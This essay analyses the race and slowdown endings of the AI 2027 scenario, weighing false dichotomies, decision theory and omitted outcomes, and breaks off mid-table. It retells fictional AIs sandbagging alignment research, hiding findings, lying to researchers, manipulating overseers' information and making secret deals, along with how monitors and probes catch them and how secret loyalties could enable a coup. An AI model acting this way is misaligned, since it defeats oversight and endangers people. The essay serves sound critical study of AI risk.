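# Race and slowdown endings in AI scenarios: what a two-branch story says and leaves out about strategic choice

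## What a two-branch scenario is and the questions it raises

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a detailed story of how AI could come to exceed human abilities within a few years. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI; Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster; Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had backgrounds in AI safety and policy; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable. The story runs to October 2027, when a committee of company managers and government officials must decide what to do about an AI system that seems to be working against its makers. The reader then picks one of two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the system at nearly full speed and humans lose control. In the "slowdown" ending, the company reassesses and builds more transparent systems, and humans stay in control.

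Rodriguez and Cox put the readership in the millions, including US Vice President Vance. Some of those readers may have come away thinking that AI strategy is one choice with two results. Whether the two endings encourage that belief, and how wrong it would be, depends as much on the form of the story as on AI. Other authors also use this form. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, each of five core scenarios splits into two paths, making ten endings.

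### Terms

Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, describes widespread and openly admitted confusion among scholars in the field over what "scenario" means, and traces complaints about it back to at least 1991. A workable definition is a detailed story of how the future could go, written so that people can examine it and not only believe it. Lifland, interviewed in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), said that a concrete story lets people point to a step and object that it would not happen.

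Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely. Lifland said the authors wrote down roughly what they thought most likely on large matters, such as timing and government involvement, then added details they knew were individually improbable. He recalled a probability of maybe 10 or 20 percent for the specific goals that the AI system acquires in the story. The year in the title was the authors' most likely single year for the arrival of human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

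Choosing the most likely event at every step would not fix this, because the resulting story would be too normal. Suppose, to take Lifland's example, that a very strange event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52 percent (1 − 0.97²⁴, if the months are independent). Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably errs in this direction. *The Use of Scenarios*, an older Hudson Institute essay, similarly warns that although plausibility is a virtue in a scenario, writers should not confine themselves to the most probable course, because real history often looks implausible beforehand.

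A branch is one continuation of a scenario, and the branch point is the event where the continuations diverge. In *AI 2027* the branch point is the committee's decision. The authors could have put it elsewhere, such as when Chinese spies steal an AI model some months earlier, or when China makes approaches about an arms control treaty and American diplomats turn them down. In the AI Futures Project's web edition, they say they explored many other branches, and they invite readers to write their own from wherever the story first goes wrong.

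In a forecast, an author says what they expect to happen; in a recommendation, they say what they think someone should do. *AI 2027* describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation", and in a footnote Kokotajlo and Lifland deny mixing the two in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, since they hope that what they depict does not happen. The authors do not endorse many of the choices in either ending, even the happier one, although they think choosing to slow down is better than choosing to race. *AI 2027* therefore makes one recommendation at the fork and very few beyond it. The team published its advice separately in July 2026, as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's authors as recommending "an international deal between all major world powers", with a verified slowdown by the United States and China. In *AI 2027*, a vote by one company's committee,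 rather than such a deal, decides which branch follows.

Alignment means making an AI system actually have the goals its developers intend. A system without those goals is misaligned. Good behaviour does not prove that a system is aligned. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain writes a document of goals and rules and trains its system on it, but cannot check whether the training worked. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A lead is the time by which one company or country is ahead of the next in AI capability. OpenBrain's lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about two months when the committee meets, so OpenBrain could pause for roughly that long before DeepCent caught up.

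### Why authors write two endings

*AI 2027* began as a single story. Its writers drafted it one period at a time, following what seemed most plausible to them, and arrived at the race ending. They then wrote a second branch because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that this branch was harder to write, since they had to reach a good outcome from a bad position.

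On AXRP, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked Lifland why a forecast should have two endings when the authors thought the race ending more likely. Lifland, trying to remember the biggest reasons, said that they wanted to show what success would look like and where the key decision points lay, that they learned something from the attempt, and that they worried a single ending would make people think them more confident than they were. He was speaking more than a year after publication, and only the wish to show a good outcome also appears in the 2025 text. Still, the worry about seeming too sure is reasonable, because a single ending in which almost everyone dies would seem inevitable. A second ending that starts from the same events shows that the outcome depends on something that happens after the fork.

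The authors wrote the slowdown ending by fixing a good result, humans remaining in control, and asking what would most likely lead to it from the branch point. This makes it less clear than readers will naturally suppose that the outcome depends on the committee's vote. If the authors had instead asked what would probably happen after a vote to slow down, they would have had to include the cases in which slowing down fails. When Filan suggested that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should, in several places, Lifland agreed. The ending is evidence that the authors could imagine a slowdown working, but not an estimate of how often one would.

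### Two tests for a false dichotomy

Govier (2009), in *More on Dichotomization*, defines a true dichotomy as a pair of alternatives that is both exhaustive and exclusive. In logical notation, (P or Q) and not (P and Q). That gives two tests:

- Coverage: do the alternatives take in every possibility?
- Exclusion: does choosing one rule out the other?

The statement "I will either drive to work or take the train" fails both tests. It omits other options, such as cycling or staying at home, and the speaker could do both by driving to the station and taking the train from there. "I will drive or I will not" passes both tests but is much less informative.

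"Slow down or do not slow down" passes for the same reason, but only with a fixed cut-off for what counts as slowing down. In the story, OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise, with extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. Once someone decides whether "almost" counts as slowing down, every possible decision falls on one side of the cut-off or the other.

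"Race" and "slowdown" name two kinds of decision, which together cover every option, but they also name two particular chains of events. Those two stories exclude each other, since one committee cannot both keep the suspect system at work and take it out of use over the same weeks, but they leave out many other possibilities. For example, the committee could slow down and the new, more transparent systems could turn out misaligned anyway, which happens in neither story. The shift from kinds of decision to particular stories is easy to miss because the labels stay the same.

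A false dichotomy can mislead people when an argument relies on it. Conces and Walters (2023), in *Something Called the 'False Dilemma Fallacy' (FDF)*, take an example from a textbook: either we legalise drugs or we keep building prisons and filling them with drug offenders; we should not keep building prisons; so we should legalise drugs. This argument leaves out fines and community service. According to the textbook, people fall for it because one alternative is so unattractive that they forget to ask whether there are only two. An ending in which AI kills nearly everyone is about as unattractive as an alternative can be, so there is a real risk that readers of a two-branch AI scenario will make the same mistake.

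Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such an argument. The usual account is that the "either-or" premise is false. Conces and Walters object that a missing alternative does not make the premise false, because one of the two listed alternatives may still turn out to be true. They prefer to add the missing alternative to the premise and see whether the conclusion still follows. Their method is more useful for *AI 2027*, since nobody can yet know which alternative will come true. Suppose someone argues that the race ending is terrible and that the slowdown ending is therefore what we will get if we avoid it. Once "or a slowdown that fails" is added to the premise, the conclusion no longer follows. There may still be a case for slowing down, but it needs other support, such as an estimate of how much a slowdown improves the odds.

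None of this shows that the scenario's authors asserted a false dichotomy. Govier also points out that a distinction is not a dichotomy, and one can distinguish two futures without claiming that there are only two. The authors describe their story as one of many possible futures and planned to pay out thousands in prizes for the best alternatives. The charge therefore has to be about what readers take from the structure. Govier (2007) raises this sort of concern about false dichotomies in general, arguing in *Two is a Small Number* that accepting them restricts imagination and limits opportunities, and that presuming a conflict has only two sides is often harmful.

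### Acts and states

Decision theorists distinguish acts, which a person chooses, from states, which are facts outside her control that also affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. Taking it and leaving it are the acts, and rain and no rain are the states.

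| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered | dry, encumbered |
| Leave it at home | wet | dry, unencumbered |

Which act is better depends on how likely rain is and how much she values each outcome. Suppose she rates a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a dry walk with one at 5 and getting wet at 0, and the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the probability of rain were below 0.5, she should leave it at home.

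Suppose a writer turns the walk into a story with two endings, both in the rain. In one, the walker leaves the umbrella and gets soaked, and in the other she takes it and arrives dry. Both endings are accurate, and a reader would conclude that she should obviously take the umbrella. But the writer has left out the right-hand column, so the reader has no reason to think about the probability of rain, which the decision depends on.

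The difficulty of alignment is a state in this sense, because no committee can decide it. Both endings of *AI 2027* appear to assume that alignment is hard enough for carrying on as before to fail, but easy enough for a few months of careful work to succeed. If it were much easier, racing might end well, and if it were much harder, a slowdown of a few months would not be enough. Lifland said on AXRP that the authors tried for a while to write a good ending for the harder case but could not make one seem realistic, mostly because of the geopolitical assumptions it required.

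The calculation above relies on the fact that carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. A slowdown is different because a rival government may well react to it, by speeding up or by offering a deal. The committee can affect the rival's behaviour but not control it, so anyone comparing the two acts needs a separate estimate of the rival's response to each.

### Four questions for any forked scenario

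These distinctions lead to four questions, which apply to a forked scenario on any subject.

1. Which outcomes are missing? Any list of specific stories leaves a remainder, the catch-all "anything else". It helps to look for acts that nobody in the story considers and, separately, for states that are the same in every branch.

2. Is the branch point one decision? A vote takes an afternoon. The result at the end of the branch may also need dozens of later choices, some of them by people who were not in the room, and some luck.

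3. What probabilities does the reader infer? The authors of *AI 2027* found the race ending more plausible, but two endings offered side by side can look like even odds. Psychologists have a name, partition dependence, for the way probability judgments shift with the number of categories on offer.

4. Which policy options does the reader infer? Someone may read the slowdown ending as a plan, or take the choices within the two endings to be the only ones available.

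The authors' disclaimers are relevant to the last two questions but don't answer them, because they are evidence of what the authors meant rather than what readers took away. Sergey, in *LessDoom*, broadly accepts the timelines in *AI 2027* and acknowledges the authors' statements that they do not recommend the slowdown ending and that things could go in other ways. The two endings are still the first thing in the scenario that he thinks needs critical examination.

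## How AI 2027 divides into two endings

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote the race ending before the slowdown ending. According to the preface to the scenario's PDF edition, the authors scrapped their draft and started over "many times" before they had a version they found plausible. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the moves of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

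The authors finished the race ending first, then went back to the committee's decision and wrote another continuation, which also went through several versions. In the drafts that led to the race ending, the October 2027 vote was presumably one event among many. It became a fork when the authors needed a starting point for a happier story.

The slowdown ending therefore has to start from the situation the race had produced by October 2027. A company depended on an AI system that was working against it, a Chinese rival was close behind, and the White House was frightened.

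### What the authors endorse and what they don't

Just before the choice of endings, AI 2027 has a box headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". In it, the AI Futures Project authors write that they "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch". They do endorse some, and give the example that they "think that the 'slowdown' choice is better than the 'race' choice". They also warn that their policy recommendations, which they had not yet published, would be quite different from what the story depicts.

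In a second box after the slowdown ending, the authors repeat that the scenario is "a forecast, not a recommendation" and concede that this ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions".

AI 2027 favors slowing down over carrying on, but it does not recommend merging the American AI companies, as the president does in the story.

The race ending of *AI 2027* is more of a forecast than the slowdown ending, which was written by working backwards from a good outcome. Readers are less likely to mistake *AI 2040* for a forecast, because AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

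### From the first evidence to the vote

Agent-4, which OpenBrain develops in September 2027, is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where it could be checked. As a result, Agent-4 wants to push research forward and treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoying constraint. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

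The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Agent-3, the previous model, monitors Agent-4 and finds that adding random noise to copies of it makes them better at some alignment research. Noise should make a system worse, unless the system was using some of its ability to do the work badly on purpose. Probes of the network's internal activity also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover while it works on unrelated things. OpenBrain's researchers then build deliberately misaligned models and find that their methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are known to raise false alarms, but together the findings worry the researchers enough to write an internal memo.

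Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note that they find it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming. Both endings therefore follow a lucky discovery. If Agent-4 had hidden its plans better, there would have been no memo and perhaps no committee, and OpenBrain would probably have gone on to something like the race ending without anyone voting for it.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they worry about DeepCent. Then a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, with India, Israel, Russia and China joining in. The White House is already alarmed by the speed of progress and by OpenBrain's power. It sets up the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government officials.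 The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off after employees protest.

The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead. They say the government could prevent this only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme to them. The chief executive, who is only pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with more safeguards.

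AI 2027 lets the reader choose between two endings, but the people in the room have heard of at least five courses of action: stop using Agent-4, carry on unchanged, adopt the compromise, sabotage the Chinese project, or negotiate. The last two are compatible with any of the others.

The committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, and 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 internally in the race ending, according to the AI Futures Project page for that ending. If the same ten people vote in both, at least two of them vote differently. The authors attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. They give no reason for the opposite vote, although the leak and the backlash happen in both endings.

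In the first days of both endings, OpenBrain does extra safety work on a system that is still running, so the endings begin less differently than their labels suggest. In the race ending, it more or less carries out the chief executive's compromise: it announces additional safety measures, edits its written rules for the system and retrains it a little with a new technique, and the warning signs go away. In the slowdown ending, it keeps Agent-4 running at first but watches it more closely and locks the shared memory through which its copies communicate, so that they have to message each other in English. The important difference is that in the slowdown ending OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 and looks for proof, whereas in the race ending its leaders are too easily convinced that they have fixed the problem. The committee could have chosen other responses along the same scale, but AI 2027 follows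 only these two.

### After a vote to continue

Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. After some debate about its safety, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027 and soon gives it more autonomy. The same month, China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Its leader fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government, and his safety experts have made him afraid of misalignment. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders argue that the US president shouldn't stop while winning, and he agrees.

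AI 2027 calls December 2027 "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future, so the October vote had not settled the matter. People could still have accepted the treaty, refused to deploy Agent-5 or refused to give it autonomy.

These later decisions are harder to get right, though, because Agent-5 increasingly controls what the committee knows. It keeps evidence that would make the members stop from appearing, and it produces evidence that encourages them to trust it. The October vote is their last big decision before that happens. The Chinese offer is a partial exception, since it comes from outside and the president doesn't need Agent-5's data to know about it.

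By 2029 the American and Chinese AIs have made a sham peace between the two countries and created a joint successor. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

### What has to go right after a vote to slow down

The committee's vote gives OpenBrain some time, but a good ending also requires several later events that the vote doesn't guarantee.

OpenBrain needs proof, so it brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The isolated copies all give the same simple excuse, that the work is too complicated for humans, but they start to contradict one another on the details. With the help of a lie detector trained on Agent-4's previous lies, the researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly solved the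 problem of understanding a neural network's internal workings, and had hidden the solution to use on Agent-5. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after this discovery.

This requires a good deal of cooperation from Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity and thinks far faster than the people locking its memory. If it had noticed and reacted, or if the interviews had turned up nothing, the four members who voted to carry on would have had a strong case for resuming. AI Futures Project has since reconsidered this step, and the treatment of a misaligned Agent-4 is one of two key differences between its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) and the original story.

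The new alignment methods have to work several times in a row. OpenBrain first trains Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in English, so people can read its thoughts and it cannot plot much without someone noticing. The researchers use it to try many training methods and compare the resulting goals with the ones they intended. By January 2028 this work has produced Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned. Safer-3 is transparent to Safer-2 but no longer to humans. Safer-4, which arrives in April, is superintelligent, and AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late. Kokotajlo and Lifland add the uncomfortable detail that OpenBrain trained Safer-1 with help from Agent-4, because humans without AI assistance could not have kept up.

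The government has to take over OpenBrain's American rivals. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to effectively shut down the five leading competitors' advanced AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, compared with about 10 percent for China's DeepCent. According to a note in AI 2027, the takeover works politically and legally because the rival companies' leaders cooperate. They do not sue, and they accept token payments in exchange for a place in the merged project.

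Most competitors in *AI 2027* start three to nine months behind OpenBrain, so they have reason to take such a deal. In the team's 2026 scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors that are only one month behind. They would presumably ask for much more, and if OpenBrain slowed down for a few weeks, it would lose its domestic lead before China became a threat.

In the hopeful ending of AI 2027, nobody can seize power, even though the merger puts a small group in control of the most capable AI. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, but none of them tries, because some have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The Safer models also think in English, which makes it harder to give them secret loyalties, and every committee member can read the logs of every conversation with the AI. Enough of the committee then votes to keep the 2028 election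 fair. AI 2027 does not say whether the committee ever gives up its power. It describes both possibilities and calls both plausible, so the hopeful ending contains a second fork, but readers are not offered a choice between its branches.

Finally, the United States and China have to avoid war and reach a deal. By December 2027 OpenBrain has lost its lead. China, afraid of the American advantage in computing power, wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if they don't. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but agree on nothing. In February 2028 Safer-3 describes three strategies to the president, including a deal, but he chooses to race.

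The deal comes from the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, which is misaligned and does not care about China. In July 2028 it secretly offers to betray the country. It and Safer-4 divide the resources of space and write a public treaty to hide their private agreement. Peace in this ending therefore depends on America having aligned its AI, China having failed to align its own, and the misaligned AI preferring a bargain to a fight.

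In both endings, China seeks a mutual slowdown within about two months of the vote, and the American government does not agree to one. If the president had agreed in November or December, either story would have changed more than it does from some of the committee's decisions, but AI 2027 does not branch on that choice.

### How slow the slowdown is

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
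| OpenBrain's main system after the vote | Agent-4, then Agent-5 | Safer-1, then Safer-2 |
| Chinese wish for a mutual slowdown | November 2027, refused | December 2027, no agreement |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Treaty | 2029, between two misaligned AIs | July 2028, between an aligned and a misaligned AI |
| Situation by the end of 2030 | almost everyone dead | humans in control, under a US-led world government |

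According to AI 2027, Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70, while Safer-1 barely reaches a factor of 20. Progress with Safer-1 is still extremely fast, since OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as its human researchers would in 20 weeks without AI. Shortly before Agent-4 arrived, the company's speed-up was a factor of 25, so the slowdown puts it roughly back where it was in late summer.

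In the slowdown ending, Safer-2 is roughly as capable by January 2028 as Agent-4 was in October. In February, Safer-3 speeds up research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for the Chinese system, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40 percent. Both countries open special economic zones for robot factories and build robot armies. Some researchers beg for more time before going beyond Safer-4, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

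In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives about four months later than in the race ending. OpenBrain spends those months replacing a system that nobody can understand with one that people can, and in the story this determines whether humanity survives. This can reasonably be called a slowdown by one company. The US president's stated strategy for competing with China is "We win, they lose", and that competition continues throughout.

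### How the later conditions add up

The ending needs proof of deception, a merger, no coup, alignment methods that work and peace with China. As an illustration, suppose that each of these five has a 70 percent chance of happening and that they are independent, so that success at one tells you nothing about the others. The chance of all five is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168,

or about 17 percent. The 70 percent is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. With 90 percent for each condition the answer would be 59 percent, and with 50 percent it would be 3 percent.

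Independence is a questionable assumption here. A competent and honest leadership would be more likely to find the proof, handle the merger well and refrain from a coup, so success at one should raise our estimate of success at the others. Suppose well-run and badly run worlds are equally common, and each condition has a 90 percent chance in the first kind and a 50 percent chance in the second. The average is still 70 percent, but the chance of all five is now (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) / 2, or 31 percent. A wider gap with the same average would raise it further.

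| Link between the five conditions (each 70% likely overall) | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 90% each in well-run worlds, 50% in badly run ones | 31% |
| 98% each in well-run worlds, 42% in badly run ones | 46% |
| All succeed or fail together | 70% |

Correlation can therefore raise the figure from 17 percent to at most 70 percent. For *AI 2027*, I would not choose a figure from this table far above 17 percent, because some of the conditions work against each other. Merging the companies makes OpenBrain faster, but it also concentrates the power that a plotter would want to seize, and it makes China more afraid and so more inclined to go to war. Such links lower the figure, and strong ones could bring it below 17 percent.

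One way to account for links between the conditions is to estimate how likely peace with China is given that the earlier steps have gone well, rather than how likely it is overall. If the estimate at every step is 70 percent, the product is 17 percent however closely the conditions are linked.

A more serious limitation is that this is the chance of only one route to a good outcome, and failing at one step need not rule out the others. If the rival companies had refused to merge, for example, the president might have become more interested in a treaty. If people have an even chance of finding a way around any condition that fails, each step has an 85 percent chance of not preventing a good outcome, and the chance of getting through all five rises to 44 percent.

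The vote can matter even if success afterward is unlikely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that slowing down leads to a good outcome 17 percent of the time and racing does so 5 percent of the time. Voting to slow down would then more than triple humanity's chances, even though a slowdown would still fail about five times in six. The committee would be choosing between two probabilities of a good outcome, although reading the two endings one after the other can easily give the impression that it chooses between extinction and survival.

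### What the authors think of their hopeful ending

AI 2027's closing box calls the slowdown ending a best guess at how humanity might "muddle through", helped by luck and by virtuous people winning power struggles, and says it is not a plan anyone should aim for. The ending was published partly to challenge optimists to write down what success would look like, because many people, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI", seemed to be aiming for something similar. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that most of the companies are arguably aiming for something closer to the race ending, on the assumption that their AIs won't turn out to be misaligned. They report from personal conversations that most people at the leading companies don't expect to need a slowdown at all.

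Kokotajlo and Alexander viewed the scenario's outcomes no more favorably in 2026. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* was an example of what muddling through might look like, and that "it doesn't end very well". In July, Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the likely outcome of an uncontrolled acceleration in AI was "as AI 2027 portrays it: oligarchy or extinction".

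In Alexander's post, extinction plainly refers to the race ending, and oligarchy presumably refers to the slowdown ending. That is a darker view of the slowdown than the published scenario gives, which leaves open whether the Oversight Committee gives up its power. Alexander states that the AI Futures Project did not officially endorse the post, but he is a co-author of the scenario. If he is right about its hopeful ending, both endings the reader can choose are failures, though of different kinds.

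Critics who worry more about AI doubt the technical side of the slowdown ending. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger of superintelligence, praises the scenario and calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented". It says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". AI 2027's own phrase about optimistic assumptions is milder but refers to the same part of the story.

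### Whether the vote is a decision or a device

There are good reasons to treat the vote as a real decision. The authors say they think one option is better than the other. The members also vote at an unusually good time, when they have some evidence of misalignment and no superintelligence yet controls what they see. In the story, almost everything that goes right afterwards depends on OpenBrain taking Agent-4 out of use before it can build Agent-5.

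The vote is also a storytelling device. Two people change their minds for no stated reason, so that the same history can continue in two ways. Readers can imagine themselves in a single dramatic meeting and remember it more easily than a long series of engineering and diplomatic choices.

Alexander places the decisive moment before the committee's vote. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he discusses "neuralese", the scenario's name for AI systems reasoning in streams of numbers that people cannot read. He hopes that when real researchers debate whether to use it, they will remember it as "the decision that doomed humanity" in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain made that choice for Agent-3 before the committee existed. The slowdown ending reverses it, and the race ending leaves it in place. On this reading, the vote matters mainly because it gives the engineers permission to go back to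 English, which a company could do without a vote. Alexander also came away thinking that safety would depend on a few groups inside the company: its leaders, its alignment team, if skilled enough, and ordinary employees, if they object.

In AI 2027, a vote to slow down is not enough for a good ending. If the interviews with the old copies of Agent-4 had failed, OpenBrain might have been back at full speed by November. The vote is close to necessary, because none of the later successes could happen as described with Agent-4 still at work. The exception is that if the committee had voted to continue in October, the president could still have accepted China's terms a month later, while humans had some control.

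## Outcomes that the two endings leave out

When the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* votes, nobody in the room knows whether OpenBrain's researchers will manage to align the systems they build next. The committee can race or slow down, and alignment can then succeed or fail. *AI 2027* covers two of these four combinations.

| | Alignment succeeds in time | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Race | No ending: humans control superintelligence, but perhaps very few humans | Race ending |
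| Slow down | Slowdown ending | No ending: a misaligned AI despite the extra care, or China in the lead |

The two endings leave out a race that produces aligned AI and a slowdown that fails. Both are at least as easy to imagine as the slowdown ending, which needs a long run of good luck. Without these outcomes, a reader can't tell how much difference the vote makes.

### An aligned race

*AI 2027* has no ending in which the race continues and the AIs turn out to be aligned, though Kokotajlo and Lifland say most people at the leading AI companies expect this outcome. An executive who expects it can dismiss the story by rejecting one premise of the race ending, that the AIs are misaligned.

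Even if the race produces aligned AI, the outcome could be bad, because an AI that reliably follows orders could follow a dictator's. The slowdown ending discusses at length how this might happen. Someone who commands an army of AI-controlled drones and robots no longer needs soldiers willing to fight for them. A president or an executive could replace subordinates with loyal AIs, keep the best political advice for themselves and give their rivals subtly worse advice. They could also train a secret loyalty into one generation of AIs and have those AIs pass it on to the next. A chief executive whose orders the AIs already follow could tell them to do this, and the authors think it probably wouldn't even be illegal.

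Nobody can carry out such a plan in the race ending, because Agent-5 serves Agent-4 and no human. If the race instead produced an aligned AI, its thoughts would not be readable as they are in the slowdown ending, so secret loyalties would be easier to hide. There would also be only weeks to settle who may give the AI orders. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the misuse of aligned AI as a catastrophic risk separate from takeover by a misaligned one.

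A good outcome is also possible if developers train military AIs to follow the law, test whether they would help with a coup, and give many people access to the same political advice. AI 2027 predicts that some powerful people would resist such measures and says it is uncertain who would prevail. A race would also leave more companies independent, because the president merges them only in the slowdown ending. But OpenBrain moves so fast that the others would probably be too far behind to act as a check on it.

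### A failed slowdown

The simplest way for a slowdown to fail is for the new systems to be misaligned too. Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's response to the scenario but speaks in it only for himself, points to a danger in choosing training methods by reading the models' thoughts, as OpenBrain does. Selecting hard for AIs that seem safe is a case of what he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training an AI against the same signal people use to catch it misbehaving. This can produce an AI that is safe or one whose thoughts only look safe. If OpenBrain got the second kind, the committee might be worse informed than before the vote, because it would have a seemingly good reason to trust the system.

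A slowdown can also fail because somebody else doesn't slow down. In the AI Futures Project's text just before the fork, OpenBrain's leaders worry that a unilateral pause could give China the lead "and with it, control over the future". This partly happens in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain has lost its lead by December. It recovers because of the merger and American cyberattacks. The attacks and the threat of more are already slowing DeepCent by about 25 percent. If the rival companies had gone to court, OpenBrain would have had twice DeepCent's computing power instead of five times as much, and might not have recovered.

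The outcome of a Chinese victory also depends on alignment. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. So the Chinese leadership orders the company to use a quick alignment method that doesn't reduce performance, and the method fails. Under the story's assumptions, China overtaking OpenBrain would probably lead to something like the race ending, with a different company at fault. If alignment were easier than the authors assume, China could win with an AI that obeys it, which is the outcome that readers who fear Chinese dominance mostly have in mind.

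### How much the vote is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is easy enough to solve even in a race, a 15 percent chance that it can be solved only with more time, and a 65 percent chance that it is too hard either way. Alignment then succeeds 20 percent of the time after racing and 35 percent after slowing down, so the vote changes the chance of success by 15 percentage points.

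Both endings assume a case in which the committee's vote decides whether alignment works, which is true in only 15 percent of cases. In the other 85 percent, alignment works or fails whatever the committee does. Slowing down therefore raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points, but someone who compares only the two endings would put the increase at 100 points, since racing fails and slowing down succeeds.

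Fifteen points would still be a very good reason to slow down when the stake is human survival. The possibility that a rival overtakes is more troublesome, because it can change which choice is better. The table below shows the chance of a good outcome after slowing down, depending on how likely the rival is to overtake and how likely things are to go well if it does. The figure to beat is 20 percent, for racing. (This is generous to racing, since it assumes that a company that races never loses its lead.)

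| Chance that the rival overtakes | Never goes well if it does | Goes well 10% of the time | Goes well 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 30% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| 70% | 10.5% | 17.5% | 24.5% |

If a rival's victory is always a disaster, slowing down stops being worthwhile once the chance of a rival winning passes 43 percent. If a winning rival has a 10 percent chance of getting a good result, the threshold rises to 60 percent. If the rival would do as well as a racing OpenBrain, slowing down is better unless the rival is certain to win.

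The 20 percent chance of an aligned race also needs adjusting, because an AI that obeys its makers doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose a small group keeps power in half of the aligned races but only a quarter of the successful slowdowns. The chance of a good outcome is then 10 percent after racing and about 26 percent after slowing down, if no rival overtakes. If a rival's victory counts as a disaster, slowing down is better on these figures until the chance of that victory reaches about 62 percent. Readers will overrate racing if they hear only about the Chinese threat, and may underrate the risk of slowing down unilaterally if they hear only about dictators.

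### Would slowing down let China win?

Sergey argues in *LessDoom* that an American slowdown drastically raises the chance that Chinese labs win, and that anyone serious about slowing down alone should write out that future. He also says that the two endings completely ignore this downside. That is too strong, because the slowdown ending does show OpenBrain losing its lead. But OpenBrain then wins it back, so Sergey is right that the story lacks an ending in which the lead is lost for good.

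A commenter under Sergey's post disputes the premise, arguing that speeding up gives a rival a reason to do the same, while slowing down gives it room to slow down. The United States and China might also reach an agreement. China may not want to race, since the commenter thought its leaders had sounded more worried about AI than American politicians had. The commenter also argues that a misaligned AI would kill everyone whichever country built it. The winner's nationality would then matter only if the AI obeys its makers and China would use it worse than the United States would, and the commenter was about 50/50 on that.

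The point about nationality is the most persuasive of these. It corresponds to the right-hand column of the table, where slowing down never comes out worse. The claim that restraint invites restraint is less certain, because a country can want a deal and still exploit a rival's pause. In *AI 2027*, China asks for a mutual slowdown in both endings, yet DeepCent uses OpenBrain's weeks of unilateral slowdown to catch up.

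Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the racers' reasoning as a game. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
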